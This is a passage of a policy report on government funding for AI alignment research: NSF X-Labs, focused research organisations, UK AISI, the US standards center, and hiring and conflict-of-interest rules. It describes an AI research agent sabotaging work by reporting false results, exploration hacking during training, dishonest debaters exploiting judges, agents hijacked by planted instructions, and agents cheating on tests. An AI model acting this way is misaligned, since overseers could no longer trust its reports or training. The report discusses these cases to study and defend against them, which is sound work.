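To reach Phase 1, a lab must control its own money, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without needing a parent institution's approval. NSF wants it to make these decisions "in days not weeks." Its leaders must normally work for it full-time. A university can host a team during Phase 0 but can't run the lab afterward. NSF funds the lab through an "other transaction," a flexible kind of federal agreement.

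NSF also wants X-Labs teams to turn early ideas into "commercially viable platforms" that private investors will then fund, whereas an FRO exists for work that no company would soon find profitable. Rodriques had urged NSF to support projects that advance a field even if they are far from any market. An FRO is therefore a much better fit than an X-Lab for building an alignment tool that every developer should use but none would buy.

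NSF has announced five topics:

- Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging
- Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics
- Super Intelligence for Physical Systems
- From Sequence to Function
- Computation at the Limit of Physics

None of the topics covers alignment. NSF announced the third in September 2026, using the words "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence." According to CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, that topic is about machines that perceive, act and learn in the physical world, including how robots work with people. NSF also asked the public for more topics that September, so an alignment topic is possible, but the process is slow. NSF announced the first topics in May 2026, and Phase 0 for them was to start in December, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.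 On the same schedule, an alignment topic announced in January 2027 would have its first fully funded lab between May and August 2028.

Neal Lane, a former NSF director and presidential science adviser, is among the program's critics, according to Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* (2026). Others worry that it will take money from universities. Correa replies that X-Labs uses only the budget of NSF's technology directorate and takes up about 2% of the agency's research money. The accounting is correct, but the directorate could have spent the money on something else. Correa also reports that the economist Pierre Azoulay, whose study of HHMI supported funding people instead of projects, doubts that government is the right funder for expanding independent labs.

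### Betting on teams

In an interview for *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, recalled wondering at earlier agencies whether funders could "bet on teams rather than bet on projects." He argued that funders who can't predict the future should copy biology and try many things, because optimizing assumes you know exactly what you want to build. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, added that Congress had wanted the directorate to experiment with new ways of funding research. Russell also helped set up the center now called CAISI, so he knows at least one institution that would care about an alignment topic.

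The argument suits a preparadigmatic field well, because when nobody knows which problem is central, a good team that can change its mind is worth more than a good plan. But good judgment is hard to recognize from outside. Caleb Watney, whose think tank developed the X-Labs idea, told Zhang that large awards make it more important to pick the right team. Few alignment teams have track records as long as the ones HHMI relied on.

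NSF's written rules are more cautious than Russell's description. Reviewers weigh the team and its mission roughly equally, and the team must describe its target outcomes over five to seven years and the benchmarks it must meet. A lab can change its technical approach freely, but it must negotiate changes to its milestones with NSF, which pays only after accepting each milestone. Some payments are for quarterly reports, but most of the money depends on measurable technical progress.

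Paying teams by milestone encourages them to propose safe milestones. Suppose a team can choose between a milestone it has a 90% chance of reaching and a much more valuable one it has a 40% chance of reaching. If NSF pays $10 million for the first, it would have to pay $22.5 million for the second to make them equally attractive to a team that is indifferent to risk. A new nonprofit with salaries to pay would need more than that. NSF tries to limit the problem by telling teams that it expects even good ones to miss some milestones, and that they can still reach Phase 2 if they do.

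Convergent tried something similar in many of its early proposals, which copied DARPA's practice of writing quantitative goals into contracts, but founders couldn't forecast the right goals years ahead. It now recommends a clear overall aim, a few points at which the team decides whether to abandon the project, and near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. X-Labs could work the same way if NSF's staff agree to changes quickly. If each renegotiation takes months, the lab will in practice have to follow a fixed plan despite its formal independence.

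### Which alignment work is FRO-shaped?

The tests sort alignment needs fairly sharply:

| Need | Can founders define the output? | Is there academic credit? | Would a company build it for everyone? | Does an FRO suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open test models with known hidden faults | Yes | Little after the first few | Probably not | Yes |
| Software for inspecting and altering open models | Yes | Little for upkeep | Mostly for its own use | Yes |
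| Verification software | Yes | Little | Increasingly | Yes in 2023, less clearly now |
| Tools based on one theory of interpretability | Yes | Some | Some have tried | Only if the theory holds up |
| A theory of how to supervise more capable systems | No | Yes | Probably not | No |

Building open test models may be the best alignment project for an FRO. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden goal in a single model. An FRO could train several hundred models of many sizes, with many kinds of fault, and include some with no fault. It could publish most of them with their training records and keep the rest secret for future tests. A doctoral student would get credit for the first such model but almost none for the two-hundredth. Few university groups could keep up the engineering work of rebuilding the collection whenever better open models appeared. But X-Labs excludes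 proposals that mainly build testbeds, so a team with this plan might not qualify.

The tests can mislead, as they would have for interpretability tools. In early 2024, a plan to build sparse autoencoders for every major open model would have passed nearly all of the tests, because it had a clear product, needed many engineers and offered little to sell. By the end of 2025, when Google DeepMind's team wrote that its own work on sparse autoencoders had been a mistake, an FRO with that plan would have spent less than half its money. Software that lets researchers read and change the activity inside any open model is a less risky product, because researchers would still need it if their theory changed.

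FROs are not suited to finding the right research question, as their supporters acknowledge. Rodriques distinguishes them from open-ended institutes, which gather talented people around a broad subject and hope for unexpected discoveries. Resolution, which favors putting talented people in the same building, is much closer to an institute, and its $160 million grant is more than three times what Convergent allows for a large FRO. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is closer to an FRO because it is organized around building one kind of AI system. But it is working directly on one of the field's central problems, which Convergent advises against.

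Few people have published plans for an alignment FRO. Convergent and ARIA ran a joint call for British FROs whose subjects included mathematics for safe AI. They chose five founding teams from nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency. One team worked on "hardware-enabled governance," meaning devices that help enforce rules about how people use AI chips, which would help governments control AI development but isn't alignment research. The first two FROs to come out of the residency work on brain mapping and ecology (Convergent Research, 2026). Marblestone and Gamick say that Convergent is also looking into FROs for controlling AI systems. The closest a government has come to funding an alignment organization of this kind is the £18 million nonprofit that ARIA canceled.

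### Will a five-year plan go stale?

ARIA's canceled call is also the best evidence for the main objection, that AI changes too fast to plan five years of work. As an invented example, suppose an FRO spends $6 million a year for five years, produces nothing usable until the end, and faces a 25% chance each year that events make its product unnecessary. The chance that the product is still needed at the end is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. A funder that never checks whether it is still needed pays $30 million, or about $126 million per useful product. A funder that checks every year and stops once the product becomes unnecessary pays about $18 million on average, or $77 million per useful product. With the same annual spending and checks, a smaller project that took two years would cost about $19 million per useful product.

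An FRO has some protection against this because its staff all work for one organization and can change direction together. The Lean FRO now plans six months ahead instead of a year ahead, because its field is "changing too quickly." It has also decided against building a debugger, which users often request, because AI agents are already good at finding and fixing bugs. Neither change required a new contract or a new team. The FRO also releases software continually, so its users would have kept most of the value if it had closed after two years.

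These changes were easy because making Lean better remained a sensible goal throughout. An FRO that discovers its product is pointless is in a harder position, because dropping it would mean laying off staff and telling donors that the original idea had failed. Convergent sits on the boards of its FROs partly to force such decisions, and a government funder would need someone in that role with the authority to stop a project.

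AI progress may also weaken the case for a large team. Convergent creates FROs mainly because some projects need more engineers than a university can hire. If AI agents can write most of the code, three researchers with a large computing budget might build in a year what once took 20 people five years. People would still have to choose what to build, maintain it as users' needs change, and persuade researchers to use it, which Marblestone and Gamick say takes extensive work on outside relationships. A government that wants an alignment FRO could start with a team of about five, ask for a usable first release within a year, and add staff only if outside researchers adopt the release.

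## Alignment research inside government institutes and national laboratories

A government can hire alignment researchers itself instead of paying for a new organization. An early British proposal, reproduced in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, was for a national laboratory called Sentinel that would research and test safe AI and act as the "brain" of a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute reasoned that controlling AI is an unsolved research problem, so regulators would need to work closely with researchers. The UK set up what is now UK AISI in November 2023 for a similar reason. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments must understand AI better to make effective policy on it.

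### What in-house researchers can do that grant holders can't

Most grant holders study models that anyone can use, while government researchers sometimes get earlier and deeper access. UK AISI tests leading models before release and learns something about how companies develop them. The American center, CAISI, has agreements that let its staff use models before and after release, according to NIST (2026). The companies also waive their terms of service so that staff can try to break a model's safeguards.

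This access is voluntary and often comes with secrecy. Under the American agreements, the center shares its results with developers in confidence. British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work. Secret findings can help a company fix its model, but they don't add to the public knowledge that justifies spending taxpayers' money on alignment.

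Governments also know things that companies can't. In 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for conversations about building nuclear weapons, developed with the US agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. Anthropic could not have worked out by itself which technical questions were dangerous, because the answers are classified. Such knowledge helps mainly against misuse and is less useful for alignment, because governments have no classified knowledge of why models deceive people.

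In-house researchers can also answer ministers quickly, in a way few grant holders could. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of their letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham then set out four principles for international talks, including independent checks on developers. He had also been talking to AI companies and other leaders, so the letter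 was only one influence on him.

### UK AISI's budget and research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that in mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its annual budget is more than twice the Alignment Project fund. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

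Only part of this funding pays for alignment research. The institute lists seven example research areas, including cyberattacks, AI's influence on people and society's resilience, and two of them fit the definition of alignment research fairly well. Its alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to make them more reliable, and its control researchers study how to oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned.

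Testing new models is different from alignment research. For example, the institute compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Ministers can use this to estimate roughly how long they have before a new hacking ability becomes freely available, but it doesn't show developers how to make a model behave.

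Testing has deadlines, so it tends to crowd out basic research. A company that offers a model two weeks before release needs an answer in two weeks, while a proof about training methods can wait. Ministers also ask about the newest model more often than about theory. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks it would focus on. All of these involve people misusing AI. The institute still continued its alignment work, launching the Alignment Project five months later.

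Government pay is another limit. Irving and other members of the alignment team left the institute to start Resolution, which received a grant almost twice the institute's annual budget. Whatever their reasons for leaving, an institute on civil-service budgets will have trouble replacing such people when donors can spend that much.

### A safety case based on debate

The institute's most developed alignment research concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used them. UK AISI's researchers had already sketched two kinds for AI, one based on a model's inability to do a certain harm, such as a serious cyberattack, and the other on safeguards that would stop the model if it tried. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) attempted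 the harder argument that a model able to cause great harm won't do so.

They imagined a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it could do one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter.

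People couldn't check all of that work, so the developers train the agent through debate:

1. A "prover" answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. An "estimator" gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The two models keep breaking down one claim at a time until it is small enough for a human, or a model that imitates human judges, to assess.
4. The developers reward both models according to the outcome.

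Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go. One game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best, even though nobody played out the alternatives. Similarly, a single line of argument between good debaters is evidence of who would have won if they had argued every point.

The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play so well that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
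2. When both play this well, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because the developers keep training the agent on its new work.
4. The setting is forgiving enough that this many errors can't cause a disaster.

For the claim about the setting, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent takes 10,000 actions before each reset and 0.1% of them are bad. The developers should expect about 10 bad actions, so they have to show that serious sabotage would take many more. In general, if one decision can do at most ρ damage and k decisions pass before the next retraining, ρk must be small compared with what is at stake. If the training signal is accurate, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned agent, grows at most in proportion to ρk√T,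 so a hundred times as many decisions would raise the limit on the loss only tenfold.

The argument has large gaps. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If its reward hardly falls, the prover probably wasn't holding back.

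A dishonest debater could also make an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The team designed its new form of debate so that this strategy loses, but the method is useful only for questions whose answers don't change when the probabilities shift slightly. Human judges may share biases that the debaters learn to exploit. Buhl and colleagues add that research taste may be hard to defend one step at a time, so even a successful debate method might not help much with choosing research problems.

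They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong alignment argument this way. In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters knew things that the judges didn't, but the improvement had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

The sketch is useful mainly because it turns a vague aim into questions for different specialists. Mathematicians can try to prove that honest play wins, and cognitive scientists can study the judges' errors. The Alignment Project's research list included both subjects, so the in-house work helped define the work the fund would pay outsiders to do.

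*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases take their name from an engineering practice but too little of its substance. Engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers mostly use one to justify a system they have already built. This objection applies less to the debate sketch, which depends on how developers train the agent and continues into its use. But the sketch barely covers earlier decisions, such as whether to build the agent.

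The sketch didn't require an unreleased model or government secrets, and two of its four authors also had posts at outside institutions. A university group could have written it, so it is weak evidence for the usual arguments for doing research in-house. But a university would have found it much harder to copy the sketch's link to a fund that could pay people to fill the gaps.

### The American center and its changes of name

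Few other governments have a comparable alignment team. Canada's institute seems to support alignment research mostly by paying outside researchers, such as the two at Amii. The American center has tested many models but has done little alignment research.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI after President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

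The 2025 change mattered more because it came with a narrower mission. CAISSI now concentrates on "demonstrable risks," such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also develops voluntary standards, assesses foreign systems and represents the US against foreign rules the administration considers burdensome. Its published list of tasks doesn't mention alignment.

Almost all of the center's technical work is measurement. In March 2026 it said it tests general abilities, dangerous abilities, Chinese models and the security of AI agents. For the security tests, its staff built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent by planting instructions in what it read. A separate program keeps varying its attacks and building on those that work, so the center can measure how much effort it takes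 to break each model. The staff found that standard security tests often overstate how well models resist attackers who adapt. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The center's closest work to alignment is its research on agents that cheat on tests to get higher scores. Finding such cases is valuable, but the center has no comparable program to develop training methods that prevent them.

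Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center currently rests on executive decisions, so an administration can change its name and mission without asking Congress.

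The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Britain added more than that to its institute's funding in one announcement, £120 million (about $160 million). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to supply the money in separate laws. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

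The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. Obernolte is also working on a broader AI bill that would give the center a legal basis and limit state AI laws. Combining the two could get the center into law faster, or make its future depend on the much more contested issue of limiting state laws.

The same center shows how exposed in-house research can be to politics. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has run the center since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on some AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to two unnamed former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.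 In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited another outlet.

Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being close to the president could bring it attention and money. The second group may be right about testing, which needs political backing to get companies to cooperate. Alignment research is more at risk, since a five-year project can't continue if the director changes every few months.

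Closeness to ministers is not always harmful. UK AISI has lasted through three prime ministers and a change of governing party, and Burnham publicly credited Rishi Sunak, a political opponent, with founding it. In September 2026, Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Britain has given its institute more stability and money than the American center has had, but no law guarantees either one independence from ministers.

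### National laboratories

The main AI effort at the US Energy Department's national laboratories is meant to speed up science rather than to advance alignment research, although their large computers, classified facilities and thousands of scientists seem well suited to alignment work. The White House announced this effort, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025, with the goal of using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Scientists who use AI this way still need models that don't invent results.

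The laboratories' AI security groups mostly study attacks and misuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, opened a center for AI security research in 2023. The Energy Department also belongs to a task force, led by CAISI, in which agencies share expertise on testing models for national security risks. No national laboratory appears to run a large alignment program, and AI Forge's rules exclude the laboratories from its projects.

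That exclusion may be a mistake. The weapons laboratories have vouched for American nuclear warheads without test explosions since 1992, by combining computer models with tests of components. Developers writing a safety case for a powerful AI system face a similar problem, because they can't give the system a real opportunity to cause a disaster to see whether it would take it. The comparison is limited, since physicists understand warheads far better than anyone understands large models. Still, an agency could cheaply find out whether the laboratories' skills transfer by paying a small laboratory team to look for flaws in a published safety case, such as the debate sketch.

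### Does an in-house team improve the other mechanisms?

In-house researchers may be valuable partly because they help distribute other funding. UK AISI's alignment staff screened hundreds of applications to the Alignment Project and advised the shortlisted teams. According to the UK government, the fund's outside board included Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. But people with full-time jobs elsewhere couldn't have done all that screening and advising.

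An in-house team could also run the hidden audits that a prize needs. It could warn an ARPA program manager when AI companies are about to solve the program's problem, and tell an FRO's funder when researchers no longer need the FRO's product.

A small improvement in grant decisions is enough to justify the team's cost. In a hypothetical example, ten researchers cost £2 million a year and advise on £25 million of grants. They would cover their cost by making the average grant 8% more valuable, before counting any research of their own.

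However, the peer-review studies from Norway and by Boudreau and colleagues suggest that expertise does not guarantee good project selection. In-house researchers may be more useful for following projects over time, as the Alignment Project's sponsors do, than for scoring proposals once.

An in-house team that advises every fund can also spread its mistakes to all of them. If five funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing an unusual idea, the chance that at least one does is about 67%, but it falls to 20% if all five follow one team with the same 20% chance. A government can keep the benefit of shared advice and limit this risk by letting the team advise every fund but make the final decision in only one.

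A government that relies on its own researchers as judges needs enough of them that a few departures don't end a program. It also has to protect part of their time for research, because if testing takes up all of it, they will gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge well.

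## Recruiting program managers and researchers who know alignment

In-house teams and ARPA programs both depend on the government hiring people whose judgment it can trust. Program managers are the hardest to hire, because a single one can decide how tens of millions of dollars are spent.

### Who could do the job

An alignment program manager needs enough research taste to choose a problem that other people will work on for years. Good teams usually have other possible funders, so the manager also needs their respect to direct them. The manager must accept procurement rules, financial disclosure and superiors who can overrule them, which may put off people who chose research for its freedom. ARIA expects its directors to cut projects that aren't working and later return to their own fields. In a field as small as alignment, a returning manager may soon need a job or a grant from someone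 whose project they ended.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could do this, but the Alignment Project offers a starting point. UK AISI found about 100 of its more than 800 applications very promising. Suppose that each came from one strong lead researcher, and that AI companies employ another 100 people as good. Suppose also that a third of these 200 could choose problems for a whole program, a third of those would give up their own research for three years, half of the remainder could meet the government's nationality and security rules, and half of those would accept its pay. That leaves

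200 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 6 people.

Most of these numbers are guesses, and the true figure could be two or 20. But the estimate multiplies the shares of people who meet each condition, so a government would double the pool either by dropping its nationality rules or by paying enough to satisfy everybody.

Britain has already relaxed the nationality condition. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, although the job in one of its older advertisements, copied on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, needed a security clearance that requires at least two years of UK residence. The American center, CAISSI, hires only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

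Neighboring fields can also supply managers. A formal verification program can draw on a much larger group of established computer scientists, as DARPA did when it hired Kathleen Fisher. Junior researchers at an in-house laboratory need less judgment about which problems to pursue if someone experienced sets their direction. The shortage is worst for managers of programs whose research problems are not yet well defined.

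### Public pay and company pay

Most offers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2026 fell between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. These figures combine a civil-service salary with a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base, about £21,600, into the employee's pension. An older advertisement had a lower base of £68,770 and a larger allowance, but the same £145,000 total.

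That ceiling is about $193,000. In 2025, Anthropic's advertised salaries for researchers often started around $300,000 and could exceed $500,000, not counting any shares. US federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent.

Shares can matter more than salary to researchers at AI companies. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected its stock market listing to be among the largest ever. A researcher who joined a few years earlier may own shares worth many times a government salary, and usually has to stay to receive those that haven't yet vested.

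UK AISI could afford to pay its most senior people more. Doubling the £145,000 package for 20 of them would cost an extra £2.9 million a year, about 4% of its £66 million budget. Their pay would rise to about $387,000, within the range of company salaries. The more likely obstacle is the effect on the rest of the civil service, where people with larger teams and more responsibility earn less.

ARIA has more freedom because the 2022 law that created it made it a separate public body, whose staff are not civil servants, and let it set their pay. This makes it a better employer than a ministry for the few people who could run an alignment program. But it still hires slowly. ARIA opened applications for its next Programme Directors in August 2026 for a start in May 2027, so successful candidates would wait up to nine months to begin.

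Some researchers will accept lower pay in return for things that companies can't offer. UK AISI gets early access to models from several companies, whereas a company's employees mostly see only that company's models. It also offers direct access to the prime minister's office and freedom from product deadlines. These advantages probably helped it recruit, but they may matter less to the most senior researchers, who can now get similar independence at a donor-funded organization such as Resolution.

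### Four ways into the US government

US agencies have several ways around ordinary federal hiring, which is slow and ranks applicants by general rules:

| Route | Limit on number | Pay | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's special hiring authority | 140 positions | Up to 150% of the Vice President's pay | Up to four years, plus two |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | None in the law | Usually the person's existing salary | Up to two years, plus two |
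| Direct hire | None for eligible jobs | Ordinary federal scales | Permanent or fixed |
| Fellowship | Set by each program | A stipend or modest salary | Often one or two years |

DARPA has the most generous hiring authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts*, its director can appoint eminent scientists and engineers without following the civil-service rules on appointments. Before December 2024, only five of these positions qualified for the highest pay, but Congress then raised the ceiling for all 140. The ceiling is 150% of the Vice President's salary, which was officially $289,400 in 2025, though a long-running freeze held the amount actually paid to $235,100. The ceiling would be about $434,000 based on the official salary or $353,000 based on the frozen one, both well above UK AISI's maximum. DARPA can also pay moving costs for up to 15 new appointees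 a year.

DARPA had nearly 100 program managers when the National Academies studied it, so the law's 140 positions should leave room for two or three who specialize in alignment. CAISI can't use the law because it covers only defense bodies. Among the US programs that fund alignment research, AI Forge is best placed to benefit.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and eligible nonprofits. The borrowed person stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agency can reimburse all or part of the cost. Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House this way from Georgetown University, which kept paying his salary and benefits and billed the government each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A professor can therefore serve for two years without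 giving up a permanent job. This suits alignment theory, where many of the strongest people are academics, but the Act doesn't cover researchers at companies.

Direct hire lets an agency skip ranking applicants and the usual preference for military veterans when it has a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. The Office of Personnel Management approved it for a range of AI jobs across the government in December 2023. Direct hire speeds up hiring but leaves pay unchanged, so it helps most with recruiting people early in their careers.

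Fellowships also mainly attract junior people. One of CAISSI's teams, which measures how AI performs in real use, accepts research associates twice a year through a National Academies program. Fellows could read proposals, run tests or reproduce a grantee's results. Few would have the standing to run a program, but some might gain it.

### Who came and who left

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce that became UK AISI, wrote in September 2023 that when he arrived that June, his department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. The institute hired partly from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and its current staff also include former Anthropic employees. Irving and other alignment researchers have since left for Resolution, while Leung stayed in government. These moves are too few to estimate an attrition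 rate, and the institute doesn't appear to publish one.

The United States also hired quickly at first. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started what the White House called a talent surge, and by July 2024 it had reported more than 200 hires. Most of these people probably helped agencies use or regulate AI rather than study alignment. One exception was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

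When the Trump administration took office in January 2025, many of the new staff were still in their probationary period, when federal employees are easiest to dismiss. In February, news outlets reported that the administration planned to cut about 500 people at NIST, although the first dismissals were far fewer. According to an essay in Lawfare, removing more cautious staff to speed up AI progress would deprive the administration of expertise without changing its strategy, because NIST mostly carries out policies that others set. Elizabeth Kelly, the safety institute's first director, also left in February and later joined Anthropic.

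The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had led early research on finding out what a model knows from its internal activity. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, which cites The Washington Post, the White House had only then realized that he had worked there. A department official gave a vaguer explanation, thanking Burns but saying the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge.

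By 30 September 2026, all six of the center's teams were marked as not hiring. A larger budget would take time to help recruiting, because a researcher thinking of leaving a secure job would notice that the center had lost two directors in three months.

### The people who know most have conflicts

Burns's case shows the dilemma most clearly, because the experience that qualified him was also why people objected to him. A government that excluded everyone with company ties would lose many of the people who have worked on the newest models. If it ignored those ties, an official could be testing a product whose success would make them rich.

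Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that directly affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Officials can comply by selling their shares, and a federal certificate can postpone the tax on the gain if they reinvest the money in government bonds or broad funds. Shares in a private company are difficult to sell, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, a listing could let employees sell.

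Divestment covers shares a researcher already owns, but leaving also means losing shares the company has promised for later years. Suppose a researcher would receive $2 million in shares over the next three years and earn $200,000 a year more than the government pays. A three-year term would cost that researcher $2.6 million, or more if the company's value grew. Few governments would pay that much compensation, and doing so would reward people for having worked at AI companies.

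Recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions about a particular company, is cheaper, but how much work the official must give up depends on the job. CAISSI's director would have to stay out of much of the center's work, since it tests models from only a few leading developers and compares them with one another. A program manager who funds university research on interpretability could recuse easily, because few of the decisions concern one company. Governments could therefore use former company researchers mainly to fund open research, and choose people without company shares to judge companies' models.

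Neither remedy changes what a manager believes. Someone who spent five years on one company's approach to alignment may sincerely think it is the best one and fund it even after selling every share. A second manager with a different background would guard against this better than a stricter ethics rule.

Agencies use term limits partly to bring in new people, and the limits also prevent anyone with company ties from holding power for long. But they make managers think about their next job, which in this field may well be at a company the program affects. A government could ban departing managers from joining AI companies for a year and pay them in the meantime. Paying one manager $350,000 would use less than 0.5% of the budget of a program the size of Safeguarded AI. Some candidates would still turn down the job, since a year away from the newest models is a serious loss to a researcher.

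Hiring from nonprofits can also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Buchanan's center at Georgetown received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows in the government might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

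One of Buchanan's main achievements was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, this overlap would look the same whether a donor's interests influenced Buchanan or the two agreed. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But the charity, now Coefficient Giving, pays for so much of the field that an agency would have few independent alignment researchers left to hire if it rejected everyone the charity had supported. Publishing funding ties and requiring written reasons for large awards is more realistic than excluding all of them.

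Officials also need to apply the rules consistently. In 2025 the White House gave a conflict-of-interest waiver to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI. A year later the same administration removed Burns. Whatever the merits of each decision, a researcher at an AI company could not have used them to predict whether a government job would last.

### Borrowing judgment through advisory boards

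A government that can't hire good judges of alignment research can ask them to advise for a few days a year instead. Advisers keep their jobs and usually their pay, so a board can include people who would never become officials. Yoshua Bengio advised on the Alignment Project while running his own organization. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks joined that council after leaving his White House post.

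Advisers can have greater conflicts of interest than employees because they still work for organizations that the program affects. US law lets agencies waive some conflicts for members of advisory committees when the need for their expertise outweighs the risk. A waiver is often reasonable when members comment on a broad research agenda, but much less so when they choose between two grant applicants.

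Boards also have too little time to run a program. Ten advisers who each gave five days a year would supply 50 days, less than a quarter of what one full-time manager provides. A manager with ten teams and quarterly reviews has 40 reviews a year to prepare for. Advisers see the program mainly through the documents that staff choose to send them, and staff who can't tell which result is surprising may never ask about it.

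Advisers can help most with a few large decisions, especially the choice of program manager. Officials who can't recognize good research taste could ask six researchers with competing approaches to alignment to question the finalists. Each adviser would declare any ties to the finalists. The advisers might disagree about which finalist had chosen the best problem, but they could tell officials which finalists understood the objections to their own plans.

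## Contracting speed and flexible legal authorities

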